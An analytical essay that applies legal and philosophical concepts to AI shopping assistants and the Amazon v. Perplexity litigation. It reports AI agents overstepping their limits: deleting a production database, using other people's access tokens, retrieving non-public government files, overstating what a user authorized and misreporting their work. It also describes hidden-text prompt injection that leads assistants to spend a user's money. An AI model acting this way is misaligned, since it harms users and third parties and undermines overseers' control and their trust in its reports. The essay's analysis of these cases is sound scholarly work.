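Their argument assumes that Ana's right to order doesn't depend on how she orders. That fits buying a kettle, since the shop sells the same kettle at the same price whether she orders it herself or through an AI system. But some rights cover only one way of acting, as when a place in a marathon entitles a runner to cover the course on foot and not by bicycle. Taking part in a support group may well be like the marathon, and Pattison and colleagues accept that some forums for humans may keep AI systems out if there is a concrete justification.

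Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only Ana's liberty to use an assistant. The shop may still have no duty to let the assistant in, just as the owners of the salad had no duty to let go of the dish. Hohfeld thought that whether to add such a duty to a liberty was a question of justice and policy. Pattison and colleagues propose changing existing law to add one, in the form of a strong presumption against blocking.

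The shop's ban doesn't settle the question of justice either. Chang reports Raz's view that the norms of a practice can explain how powers create reasons only if the practice is desirable, all things considered. So the shop's reasons for the ban matter.

### The shop's reasons

One reason is the load that AI systems place on platforms. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an AI system answering a single user's query may produce 20 times as much traffic as a human user. But most AI traffic comes from programs that collect training data, which by one estimate produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as AI systems working for users.

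Another concern is that fraud becomes harder to detect. A website can spot some attackers because they behave like programs, for example by requesting pages at an inhuman speed, but this method is less useful once honest customers use programs too.

A third party's data raises a different problem, which *Delegation Rights* illustrates with messaging services. An assistant that summarizes Ana's chats also reads what her friends wrote. They haven't authorized this, and Ana can't waive their claims. She may read the messages herself, so the objection is mainly to letting a company's software read them and perhaps keep a copy.

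Pattison and colleagues would let a platform restrict AI systems in response to a concrete risk, provided that the restriction reduces the risk, no milder measure would do, and the costs don't outweigh the benefits. Evidence of the risk can come from past incidents or safety tests. In March 2026, Wikipedia banned an AI system that had been editing and creating pages. Pattison and colleagues think the ban met this standard because large numbers of such systems could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes.

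By this test, server load might justify limiting how many pages Ana's assistant can open, or charging for more, but it would hardly justify a complete ban. The risk of fraud might justify making the assistant identify itself, which Pattison and colleagues want anyway. Protecting the shop's own assistant from competition wouldn't justify any restriction. Pattison and colleagues are less certain about advertising revenue, but point out that people may already use software that blocks adverts.

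Suppose that Ana ignores the ban and the shop fills the order. She is then in the landowner's position. She authorized the purchase, so it is hers, even though she broke the shop's terms by making it this way. The shop could go further and provide that orders from assistants don't count as orders, just as her employer could limit her power to buy. But an ordinary ban concerns who may use the shop's computers, and Ana's instruction can't settle that on the shop's behalf. (Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about this kind of access.)

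### Who should have the final decision?

*Delegation Rights* treats the dispute as an economic problem. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorize software to use her existing account privileges on her behalf. The right is revocable and limited in scope. It is also "identity-preserving", meaning Ana remains the shop's customer, and "mode-specific", meaning it covers only how she uses the account. It gives her no right to extract data in bulk or get around security.

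The paper compares three regimes. Under platform control, the shop can refuse any assistant. Under user control, Ana has a protected right to use one. Under certified delegation, she has that right only if the assistant meets a safety standard, and otherwise the shop can refuse it.

In the paper's model, the user, the AI provider and the platform each invest before they know how they will divide the benefits. The user works out preferences and ways of using the assistant, the provider adapts its software to the site, and the platform maintains its systems and prevents fraud. They then bargain over the value they have created. The model divides it by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. The provider's share is

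(2V + v(user, provider) + v(provider, platform) − 2v(user, platform)) / 6

where V is the net value that all three produce together, and each v is the value that two of them can produce without the third. The only term that differs between platform control and user control is v(user, provider). It is zero under platform control, because the platform can shut the assistant out.

For example, suppose that all three together produce 12, the user and the platform alone produce 6, and the provider and the platform alone produce 3. Suppose also that the user and the provider could produce 3 without the platform's cooperation if they had protected access. The shares would be:

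| | User | AI provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| User control | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

User control moves a payoff of 1 from the platform to the user and the provider. More importantly, the user and the provider keep more of the return on any extra investment, so they invest more. This reduces what economists call hold-up, where people invest too little because another party could later use its control to take part of the return.

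However, user control leaves a safety problem. Automated use creates risks for the platform and other people. The provider can reduce these risks by investing more in safety, but it invests too little because it receives only a third of the benefit. Certified delegation addresses both problems by offering protected access as a reward for meeting the standard.

The paper illustrates this with simulations whose parameters aren't estimated from any real market. In the main simulation, welfare falls short of the best possible outcome by 19.5% under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% under certified delegation. Some printed figures don't match the paper's formulas. For example, expected risk under certified delegation should be about 0.03 instead of 0.02. But recalculating welfare from the listed investments still puts the regimes in the same order.

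A bigger limitation is that a platform's veto doesn't directly prevent any harm in this model. It only discourages investment, including investment in safety, so platform control does slightly worse than user control even on risk. To show where platform control could be better, the paper raises the baseline risk and assumes that only 15% of the provider's investment under user control goes into security. Platform control then does better in about 46% of the combinations tested. The model therefore explains well why a veto discourages investment, but its assumptions largely settle whether a veto keeps people safe, which is the platforms' main argument.

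Certified delegation also requires deciding who does the certifying. *Delegation Rights* notes that platforms know their own systems best but could use safety rules to exclude competitors, while governments may be too slow. It identifies advantages in using independent auditors under public oversight, especially where the platform competes with the provider.

Warner's draft has a similar structure. It would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. AI providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The Commission could recognize independent certification bodies. Platforms could set reasonable security standards and charge reasonable fees for heavy use. A platform that rejected an AI system under its security standards would have to report its reasons to the Commission, and the provider could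 fix the problem or appeal. Warner introduced the bill in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The draft's "right" to appoint an AI system is largely a power in Hohfeld's sense. By appointing a registered assistant, Ana would put a large shop under a duty to let it in, unless the shop had a permitted ground for refusing. Hohfeld gave the similar example of a traveller who, by applying properly and offering to pay, could put an innkeeper under a duty to take him in. The innkeeper could escape this only by going out of business.

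## Can initiation, possession and entitlement really be separated?

If initiation, possession and entitlement are separate, all eight combinations of answers to the three questions should be possible. In the table, Ben is Ana's partner, and Ana is entitled if she has the right to have a kettle bought on the account in question.

| Did Ana initiate it? | Did she or her software hold the means? | Was she entitled? | Case |
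|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She tells the assistant in her browser to buy a kettle for at most $40, and it does. |
| Yes | Yes | No | She tells it to pay with Ben's card, which her browser has saved. Ben hasn't agreed. |
| Yes | No | Yes | She asks for the kettle, but the provider holds her session and she can't stop the order. |
| Yes | No | No | She hides text in a recipe she sends to Ben, and his assistant buys her a kettle on his account. |
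| No | Yes | Yes | She asks for a comparison, and a seller's hidden text leads the assistant in her browser to spend her money on a kettle. |
| No | Yes | No | The same thing happens, but the assistant pays with Ben's card. |
| No | No | Yes | A thief copies her session token, changes her password to lock her out and orders a kettle. |
| No | No | No | Ben orders a kettle on his own account and has it sent to her. |

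A "yes" under entitlement doesn't mean that whoever placed the order had Ana's authority. When the seller's text triggers the purchase, Ana was entitled to buy the kettle, but she hadn't authorized anyone to buy it for her. Copying a token leaves the original with Ana, so the thief has to change her password to lock her out. Until then, she could still place or cancel an order herself.

Each row gives the answers for Ana only. The seller who hid the text initiated an order, but had no means of his own and no right to it, so he gets the same answers as Ana when she tricks Ben's assistant. The thief gets the same answers as Ana when she uses Ben's card. The three questions don't measure how badly anyone behaved, so this doesn't mean she behaved as badly as the thief. If Ben had once told her to use the card whenever she liked, all three answers would be yes.

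### Cases from 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding assistant deleted the company's production database, which customers were using. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the assistant was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It found a token in an unrelated file and, without being asked, used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds.

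PocketOS didn't initiate the deletion of its database, but the token that made the deletion possible was its own, and it was entitled to delete the database. Ana is in the same position when hidden text leads an AI system to spend her money, except that in her case the seller initiated the order. Nobody wanted PocketOS's database deleted, so either the model initiated the deletion or nobody did.

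The assistant later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If that is accurate, and if it can intend anything, it meant to delete something but not the production database, just as Hamlet meant to kill the man behind the curtain but not Polonius.

Railway, the platform that hosted the database, agrees with Crane about initiation. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that nobody told the assistant to delete a database. Crane and Railway disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web domains. Crane says he had no idea it could delete anything, and that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it, and that this token had the widest access available.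 He concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Of the options he lists, only the one for third-party apps seems to restrict which operations the holder can perform, so Crane may be right that he couldn't have had an ordinary token just for domains.

They also disagree about the damage. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the backups were gone too and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, and Abdelwahab says the backups had only looked unavailable. Neither disagreement changes the three answers. Even if PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token, the one it had could delete the database.

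In this case too, PocketOS had the means to delete its database but not to undo the deletion. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume from its dashboard, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

Two other cases come from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. In it, Anthropic describes how its staff used the model before release. One person asked it for a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on the code host GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it found and used an access token that it was aware belonged to someone else.

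The user initiated the pull request and presumably had the right to make it, so if the act is described as "proposing this change", the answers for initiation, possession and entitlement are all yes. If it is described as "proposing this change from someone else's account", only the answer for possession is yes. The same event therefore belongs in two rows, and anyone who leaves out the description can pick the row that suits them. The log doesn't help, because the only person identified in it would be the token's owner, who had nothing to do with the request.

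In the other case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, and used it to ask a chatbot a question in a public channel under its own user's name. The account was the user's, so the answers are no, yes and yes. Someone could dispute this by arguing that the broad permissions Anthropic had deliberately given the model on that computer covered the token. But permission to use a computer is mainly permission to access what is on it, and doesn't imply that the user had agreed to post in front of colleagues.

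Anthropic used another model to check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work and found occasional further cases of Opus 4.6 acquiring tokens too aggressively. In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model got around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a related problem occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. They are mostly a reason not to rely on an assistant's own statement of what the user permitted.

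In the Australian case, the AI system used no credential. During an internal OpenAI test in June 2026, a system researching public spending on medicine retrieved non-public files from a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament and quotes an email in which OpenAI says that the model needed no private account or password.

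OpenAI was both the user and the provider. It had asked for research, so it didn't initiate the act. It had possession because its software could get the files, but it had no entitlement to them. OpenAI didn't know beforehand that its software could do this, just as Crane didn't know what his token could do, but possession as used here doesn't require such knowledge. The agency that ran the website could in principle have refused the requests, but it didn't notice them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why.

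The "no" under initiation depends on OpenAI's own statement that its models "took actions we did not intend," quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The exact wording of the task would be better evidence. If the task had asked for non-public data, OpenAI would be in the position of Ana using Ben's card. According to Information Age, the system lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI may have been careless about whether this would happen, but that isn't the same as settling that it would.

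Accounts also conflict about how far the system went. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* says it accessed three other government systems. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls its contact with three other agencies' websites "entirely normal" and says it reached only public information there. According to Information Age, documents tabled in November show that the system had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those agencies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which doesn't match either account very well. It was also unclear whether anyone had broken the law, and the government set up a taskforce to investigate. But even if OpenAI committed no crime, it could still have had no right to the files.

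Live Science also reports that AI systems took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mistakes in the set-up had made some of the tasks difficult or impossible to finish as intended, and some systems looked for other ways to finish them. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that much of what people call autonomy is AI systems filling in blanks that people leave. If that were true of everything these systems do, whoever set the task would have initiated whatever followed. His description fits an assistant choosing the colour of Ana's kettle, but it doesn't fit the PocketOS deletion well, because the task of fixing a problem in a test environment didn't leave open whether to delete the production database.

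OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, over a tendency rather than a single act. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model fell short on staying within scope and authorization, and on how it reported its work to users. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes it pushing ahead with tasks without asking for the user's permission. For such an act, the answer would typically be "no" on initiation and "yes" on means. The answer on entitlement would depend on whose account the model used, which is harder to find out if the model misreports its actions.

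The severity of the problem is hard to judge because the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests of a model it didn't release. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both accounts can be true because they concern different models, but they suggest that new versions don't automatically get better at staying within scope.

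### Acts that need a right

The table is about ordering kettles, and a similar table about selling might not have an example for every row. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to sell Ben's bicycle on a marketplace without asking him. It posts an advert, a buyer pays, and Ana hands the bicycle over. The usual rule is that people can't transfer ownership they don't have, so Ben still owns the bicycle, and arguably Ana hasn't sold it. If she hasn't, nobody can initiate a sale without being entitled to make it, and two of the eight rows are empty for sales.

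J. L. Austin described an even clearer case in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). A man smashes the bottle against a new ship and announces that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*, but he isn't the person chosen to name it. Austin called this a misfire. The wrong person went through the procedure, so the ship wasn't named. Dismissing an employee and giving someone authority work the same way.

However, the man did smash a bottle, and Ana did post an advert, take the money and hand over the bicycle. She could do these things with or without the right to, so the three questions apply to them just as they apply to ordering a kettle. We can then ask whether what she did was also a sale. Separating initiation, possession and entitlement helps explain why it wasn't, because Ana meant to sell the bicycle and was able to hand it over, but lacked only the right to sell it.

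More exactly, she lacked a power in Hohfeld's sense. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, even someone who doesn't own a thing can have the power to sell it. Suppose Ana leaves her watch for repair with a jeweller who also sells watches, and the jeweller sells it to a customer who buys it in the ordinary way and suspects nothing. The customer now owns the watch. The jeweller had the power to sell it but wronged Ana by doing so. The jeweller was therefore entitled to sell in the sense of having the power, but not in the sense of being permitted to use it, and only the power is necessary for the act to be a sale.

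Other verbs apply only when the person is not entitled to do what they did. Nobody can steal their own bicycle or trespass on their own land. Calling the Medicare incident a "hack" or a "breach" implies a lack of entitlement, while "retrieved non-public files" comes much closer to leaving that question open. Most of what an AI system does directly can be described without settling whether anyone was entitled to do it. A click has the same effect on the computer whether or not anyone had the right to make it, and PocketOS's database disappeared even though nobody had authorized its deletion.

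The difficulty comes back when we describe those operations as buying, paying or selling. The law may bind Ana to a purchase she didn't authorize anyone to make, if she led the shop to believe she had (lawyers call this apparent authority). So we may need to know something about entitlement before we can say who initiated the purchase, as opposed to who clicked the button.

### When holding something gives a right to it

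Possession sometimes confers entitlement. A bearer instrument is a document that promises payment to whoever holds it. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, someone may be entitled to enforce such an instrument without owning it, and even while possessing it wrongfully. A thief would therefore be entitled to payment on a stolen bearer cheque simply because he has it.

The classic case is the English decision *Miller v Race* (1758). A robber took a banknote from the mail, and it later reached Miller, an innkeeper, who gave full value for it in the course of his business without knowing about the robbery. The Bank of England refused to pay him. Lord Mansfield held that Miller was entitled to the note, because people use banknotes as money and trade would suffer if they had to investigate where each one came from.

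But the robber had possessed the same note and had no right to keep it. Miller had a right because he had the note and had also paid for it honestly. The thief with the bearer cheque also has a weaker claim than it first appears. He may be able to demand payment from the bank, but the owner can still sue him, and a bank that pays someone it knows has no right to the cheque generally still owes the money. A person can therefore be entitled to an object like this against one party but not another, so we have to specify the party.

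A computer that accepts a "bearer token" gives its holder only access, though the term invites the same reasoning about credentials. No rule gives the thief who copied Ana's token a claim to the kettle or to her money. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system honoured the deletion request because it was authenticated, but he doesn't suggest that the assistant had any right to delete the data. Authentication would have given it that right only if Railway and its customers had agreed to treat the token like a banknote.

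People do make such agreements about some digital things. Suppose a shop's terms allow whoever presents a gift card's code to spend it, and Ana finds a code on the pavement. The shop has to accept it from her, but the person who lost it can still demand the money back. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code has a rule for certain digital assets that resembles *Miller v Race*. A buyer who gains control of the asset takes it free of anyone else's claim if they also pay for it in good faith and have no notice of any such claim.

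In these cases we can learn a good deal about who is entitled by finding out who has possession, but the two questions are still different. If holding a note and being allowed to demand payment were the same thing, the rule "Whoever holds this note may demand payment" would be empty.

### Norms in judgements of cause

The hardest objection to answer is about initiation. In a 2008 experiment, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave 18 students a story about a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative staff may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, although the receptionist keeps reminding the professors of the rule. One morning Professor Smith and an administrative staff member each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

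The students rated how much they agreed that each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for Professor Smith and −1.2 for the staff member. Both had done the same thing that morning, with the same effect on the supply of pens. If people judge who caused something partly by who was allowed to do what, we may be unable to fill in the table's first column without looking at the third.

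Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe offered an explanation in *Cause and Norm* (2009). To find a cause, we consider how things would have gone if something had been different, and we mostly consider changes that would replace something abnormal with something normal. We more naturally think that the professor could have left the pen alone than that the staff member, who was free to take one, could have done so. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that this habit is useful because it directs our attention to what we would do best to change.

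Two of Hitchcock and Knobe's other experiments count against the idea that the students were simply blaming the professor. In one, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist approves it properly, and the patient recovers. People were more inclined to say that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, although a recovery is nothing to blame anyone for. In the other, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at the same time, and people named the wire that wasn't supposed to be there as the cause. But Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argued in 2016 that when a story is about people, participants tend to interpret a question about cause as one about who is accountable. If they are right, the pen experiment shows less about causation than it seems to.

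In the dispute over PocketOS, Crane and Abdelwahab mostly agree about the sequence of events, but each singles out steps that depart from what he thinks should have happened, which is the pattern Hitchcock and Knobe describe. Crane emphasizes that Railway carried out an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation, which he considers indefensible, and that Cursor's safeguards failed. Abdelwahab describes Railway's handling of the request as normal behavior that customers' programs had always relied on, and emphasizes that the token was too broad and that the assistant misinterpreted its task.

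On Hitchcock and Knobe's account, though, norms affect which facts we mention, not the facts themselves. The receptionist would have had a pen if either the professor or the staff member had left one on the desk. Initiation is also different from causing the problem. The professor and the staff member each settled that they would take a pen, and each could reach the desk. They differed only in what they were allowed to do, and the students' ratings reflected that difference. Likewise, whichever step we call the cause of PocketOS's loss, none of PocketOS, Cursor or Railway had settled that the database would be deleted.

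This reply depends on intention being free of norms, and a better-known experiment of Knobe's, from 2003, casts doubt on that. Participants read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the programme goes ahead. Of these participants, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally. Others read a version in which his attitude was the same but the programme would help the environment, and only 23% of them said that he had helped it intentionally.

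Suppose Ana tells her assistant to use whatever store credit is on the account, knowing that this will use up Ben's credit and not caring. Knobe's results suggest that many people would say she used up Ben's credit intentionally, but fewer would say the same about a side effect that helped him. By Anscombe's test, neither effect is intentional, because neither was among her reasons. Keeping initiation separate therefore requires Anscombe's narrower sense of intention, which doesn't always match ordinary usage. This makes "initiation" partly a technical term, and "who did this intentionally?" a risky way to ask about it.

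Norms also affect how we read an instruction. What a task normally involves helps determine whether a step is a detail the user left open or an addition to the task. Restarting a program might well be part of a routine repair, but deleting a database isn't. These norms concern what a request means, and they can be separated from the question of who has the right to have it carried out. If Ana writes "pay with the card ending in 4417", she has specified the same purchase whether the card is hers or Ben's. Whose card it is affects whether she was entitled to make the purchase, not whether she initiated it.

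With a vaguer instruction, the same discovery could be good evidence. Suppose Ana had written only "pay with the saved card", and the browser had saved both her card and Ben's. Since she had no right to use Ben's, there would be a reason to think she meant her own. Similarly, the person at Anthropic who asked for a pull request had no right to use someone else's account, which is one reason to think the request didn't include using one.

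## Who accessed Amazon when Perplexity's assistant shopped there?

In 2026, two US courts had to decide what an AI company is legally doing when its assistant shops in a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon. In March a court sided with Amazon, and in August a higher court sided with Perplexity. The courts disagreed less than these outcomes suggest, because the first decided whose permission Perplexity needed and the second decided whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers at all.

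### From the screen to Perplexity and back

Comet runs on the user's own computer, like most browsers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the assistant works. If Ana sends it to Amazon for a kettle, it repeats these steps until the task is done:

1. Her browser fetches a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
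2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it, with her instructions, to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction to perform some operation on the page.
4. The assistant performs the operation in her browser, which then contacts Amazon for the next page.

Amazon's servers exchange data only with Ana's browser, but Perplexity's servers choose each step.

Amazon objected to this before Comet came out. Its terms allow AI systems to use only the public parts of the site and require them to identify themselves. They could do so in the user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request that names the software making it. Perplexity declined to label the assistant there. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* considers this unremarkable, since browsers and privacy tools leave out identifying strings every day. In a letter of October 2025, Amazon (2025) called the omission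 intentional evasion that interfered with managing security risks. Amazon also complained that the assistant didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. It sued in November. Perplexity explained the lawsuit by saying that AI systems "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

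### Whose permission did Perplexity need?

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, and so obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, found that Amazon would probably succeed. A central issue was whether the customer's consent was enough, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Chesney found that the assistant had the customers' permission, but not Amazon's, to enter their accounts.

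She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival social media platform, used Facebook accounts with their holders' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its own servers.

This reasoning is about entitlement, and it assumes that Perplexity itself accesses Amazon. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, calls this the "distinct accessor" framing, in which the provider is like a friend whom the customer sends to the shop. In the rival "extension" framing, the provider is more like the browser the customer shops with, and only the customer's own right of access matters.

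Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its AI systems out of the protected parts of Amazon and to delete the customer data it had collected there. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Whose access was it?

Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that when the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding an injunction based on a decades-old statute. On 4 August a three-judge panel lifted the injunction. The judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorization, because they thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

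The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The panel took "whoever" to mean a person, citing a dictionary and a statutory definition. It concluded that the assistant, however advanced, was a tool and couldn't access anything in the statute's sense. But the statutory definition also covers companies, so it doesn't exclude Perplexity, and people can break into computers with tools. The panel therefore also had to ask whether Perplexity had used the assistant to access Amazon.

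It took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Van Buren was a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in exchange for money. His department's policy forbade this by limiting what he could search for, but it didn't bar him from entering the database. He was entitled to search it, so the Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access.

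The panel held that the user enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but in the panel's view those activities by themselves don't amount to entry.

*Power Ventures* seemed to support the opposite conclusion, but the panel noted that the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed authorization. The facts also differed. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The panel found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a browser extension collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The court in that case didn't regard this as accessing Facebook's servers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool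 or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity's assistant did more than the extension, but in neither case did the company's servers communicate directly with the platform's.

The panel also relied on lenity, the rule that courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule matters even in a civil suit like Amazon's because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, its users might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting, and the panel doubted that Congress wanted that. This is a good reason to read the statute narrowly, but it doesn't help show who accessed Amazon. Users would face the same risk if Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly, and the panel suggested that such a case might be decided differently.

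Amazon also sued under a California statute that defines access more broadly. The panel again decided that the user was "the person accessing or causing the access". Ana's request and Perplexity's instructions both caused the visit, so this answer makes more sense if "causing" means something like initiating.

The panel decided only whether Amazon's claims were likely to succeed on the evidence so far. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass), and whether a company could control an assistant so closely that the company itself entered a website through it.

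The two courts' answers are compatible. Ana may have been the one who accessed Amazon even if Perplexity lacked Amazon's permission, and the panel never said Perplexity had that permission.

### Does it matter which computer sends the request?

Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's browser, Safari, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without making Apple the shopper. It also argued that any intention to enter a protected area, such as the checkout, was the user's. Several outside groups supported Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the browser maker Mozilla were among those behind *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF later restated the main point, that users operate the tool and Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against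 Perplexity's AI Agents* (2026) describes another brief, which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed together, urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the statutes.

Amazon replied that the assistant was not a passive browser feature. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site.

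Amazon has a point that Perplexity's assistant differs from Safari. Safari's autofill enters details that the user saved earlier, while Perplexity's servers work out what to do on a page that Ana may never see. But Ana asked for the visit, and deciding to make a visit is different from choosing its steps. Her decision is a better reason to attribute the access to her than the route her request took.

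Deciding who accessed a computer by the route the communication took would give strange results elsewhere. In 1988 Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and brought down parts of the early internet, and he was later convicted under the CFAA. The worm reached most of its victims from computers that weren't his, so if access required direct communication, he would have accessed very few of them. Techdirt points out that nobody else had asked Morris's program to do anything, which is the more relevant difference between it and Perplexity's assistant.

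Suppose a fraudster persuades Ben to install remote-control software and then empties his bank account through it. The bank exchanges data only with Ben's computer, yet it would be odd to say that Ben accessed the account and the fraudster didn't. The panel could avoid this result because it left open that a company could enter a site by controlling an assistant. But then access depends on who controls the software and for what purpose, and the data's route is only evidence of that.

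Where the browser runs is fairly good evidence of possession, since Perplexity needs Ana's own browser to be running, but a provider with a cloud browser could enter her account while she is asleep. A law against breaking in might reasonably treat these arrangements differently. But the difference seems irrelevant to an order that Ana asked for. She could send the same message through either product and get the same kettle, yet on the panel's reasoning she might be the one accessing Amazon when she uses Perplexity, while the provider might be the one when she uses the cloud browser. Wu therefore calls architecture a poor long-term test, since AI systems increasingly run on providers' machines.

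### Who pressed the button?

Copyright law has dealt with a similar problem. In *Cablevision* (2008), a cable company offered customers a video recorder that it kept on its own premises. They chose a programme at home, and the company's equipment copied it. The appeals court held that the customer made the copy. By the same reasoning, Ana would be the one accessing Amazon even through a cloud browser running on another company's machine.

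The *Cablevision* court contrasted a machine that automatically obeys a command with an employee who takes a customer's request and operates the copier. Ana's assistant falls somewhere between the two. As with Cablevision's recorder, no employee considers her request. But the recorder copied the programme the customer had picked, while the assistant may pick the kettle itself. The assistant is therefore more like the recorder when it visits Amazon, as Ana specified, than when it chooses a product.

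In *Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Aereo was performing television programmes, even though subscribers selected them and Aereo's equipment sent them automatically. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* contrasts this with *Netcom* (1995), in which Netcom's computers automatically copied a user's post to an online newsgroup. Netcom's copying was a by-product of running newsgroups, whereas Aereo had built its whole system around the infringing act. On this view, Perplexity is closer to Netcom because its assistant can use any website. It would be more like Aereo if, as Amazon alleges, it changed the assistant's user-agent string to get past Amazon's blocks. The panel mentioned that dispute in a footnote but didn't resolve it.

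A design meant to defeat a block may well be a reason to hold its maker responsible, but it is a less persuasive reason to say that the maker entered. Lock picks also have a specific purpose, yet the person who breaks in is the burglar using them, not their maker.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) in comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). As he reads the case's murky facts, ticket brokers used RMG's software to grab scarce tickets, and RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the panel's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with claims against the brokers alone, or whether the case suggests that Amazon should beat Perplexity on other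 grounds. RMG's position is worse than Perplexity's on the panel's test because the requests did pass through RMG's network, though the brokers still decided which tickets to go after.

Wu would replace the architecture test with the question of whose task the assistant was carrying out. If it was the user's, courts should presume that the provider shares her authorization, wherever its servers are. The platform could rebut that presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular access for its own purposes. An assistant that went through Ana's old orders to help Perplexity develop a product, for example, would no longer be carrying out her task.

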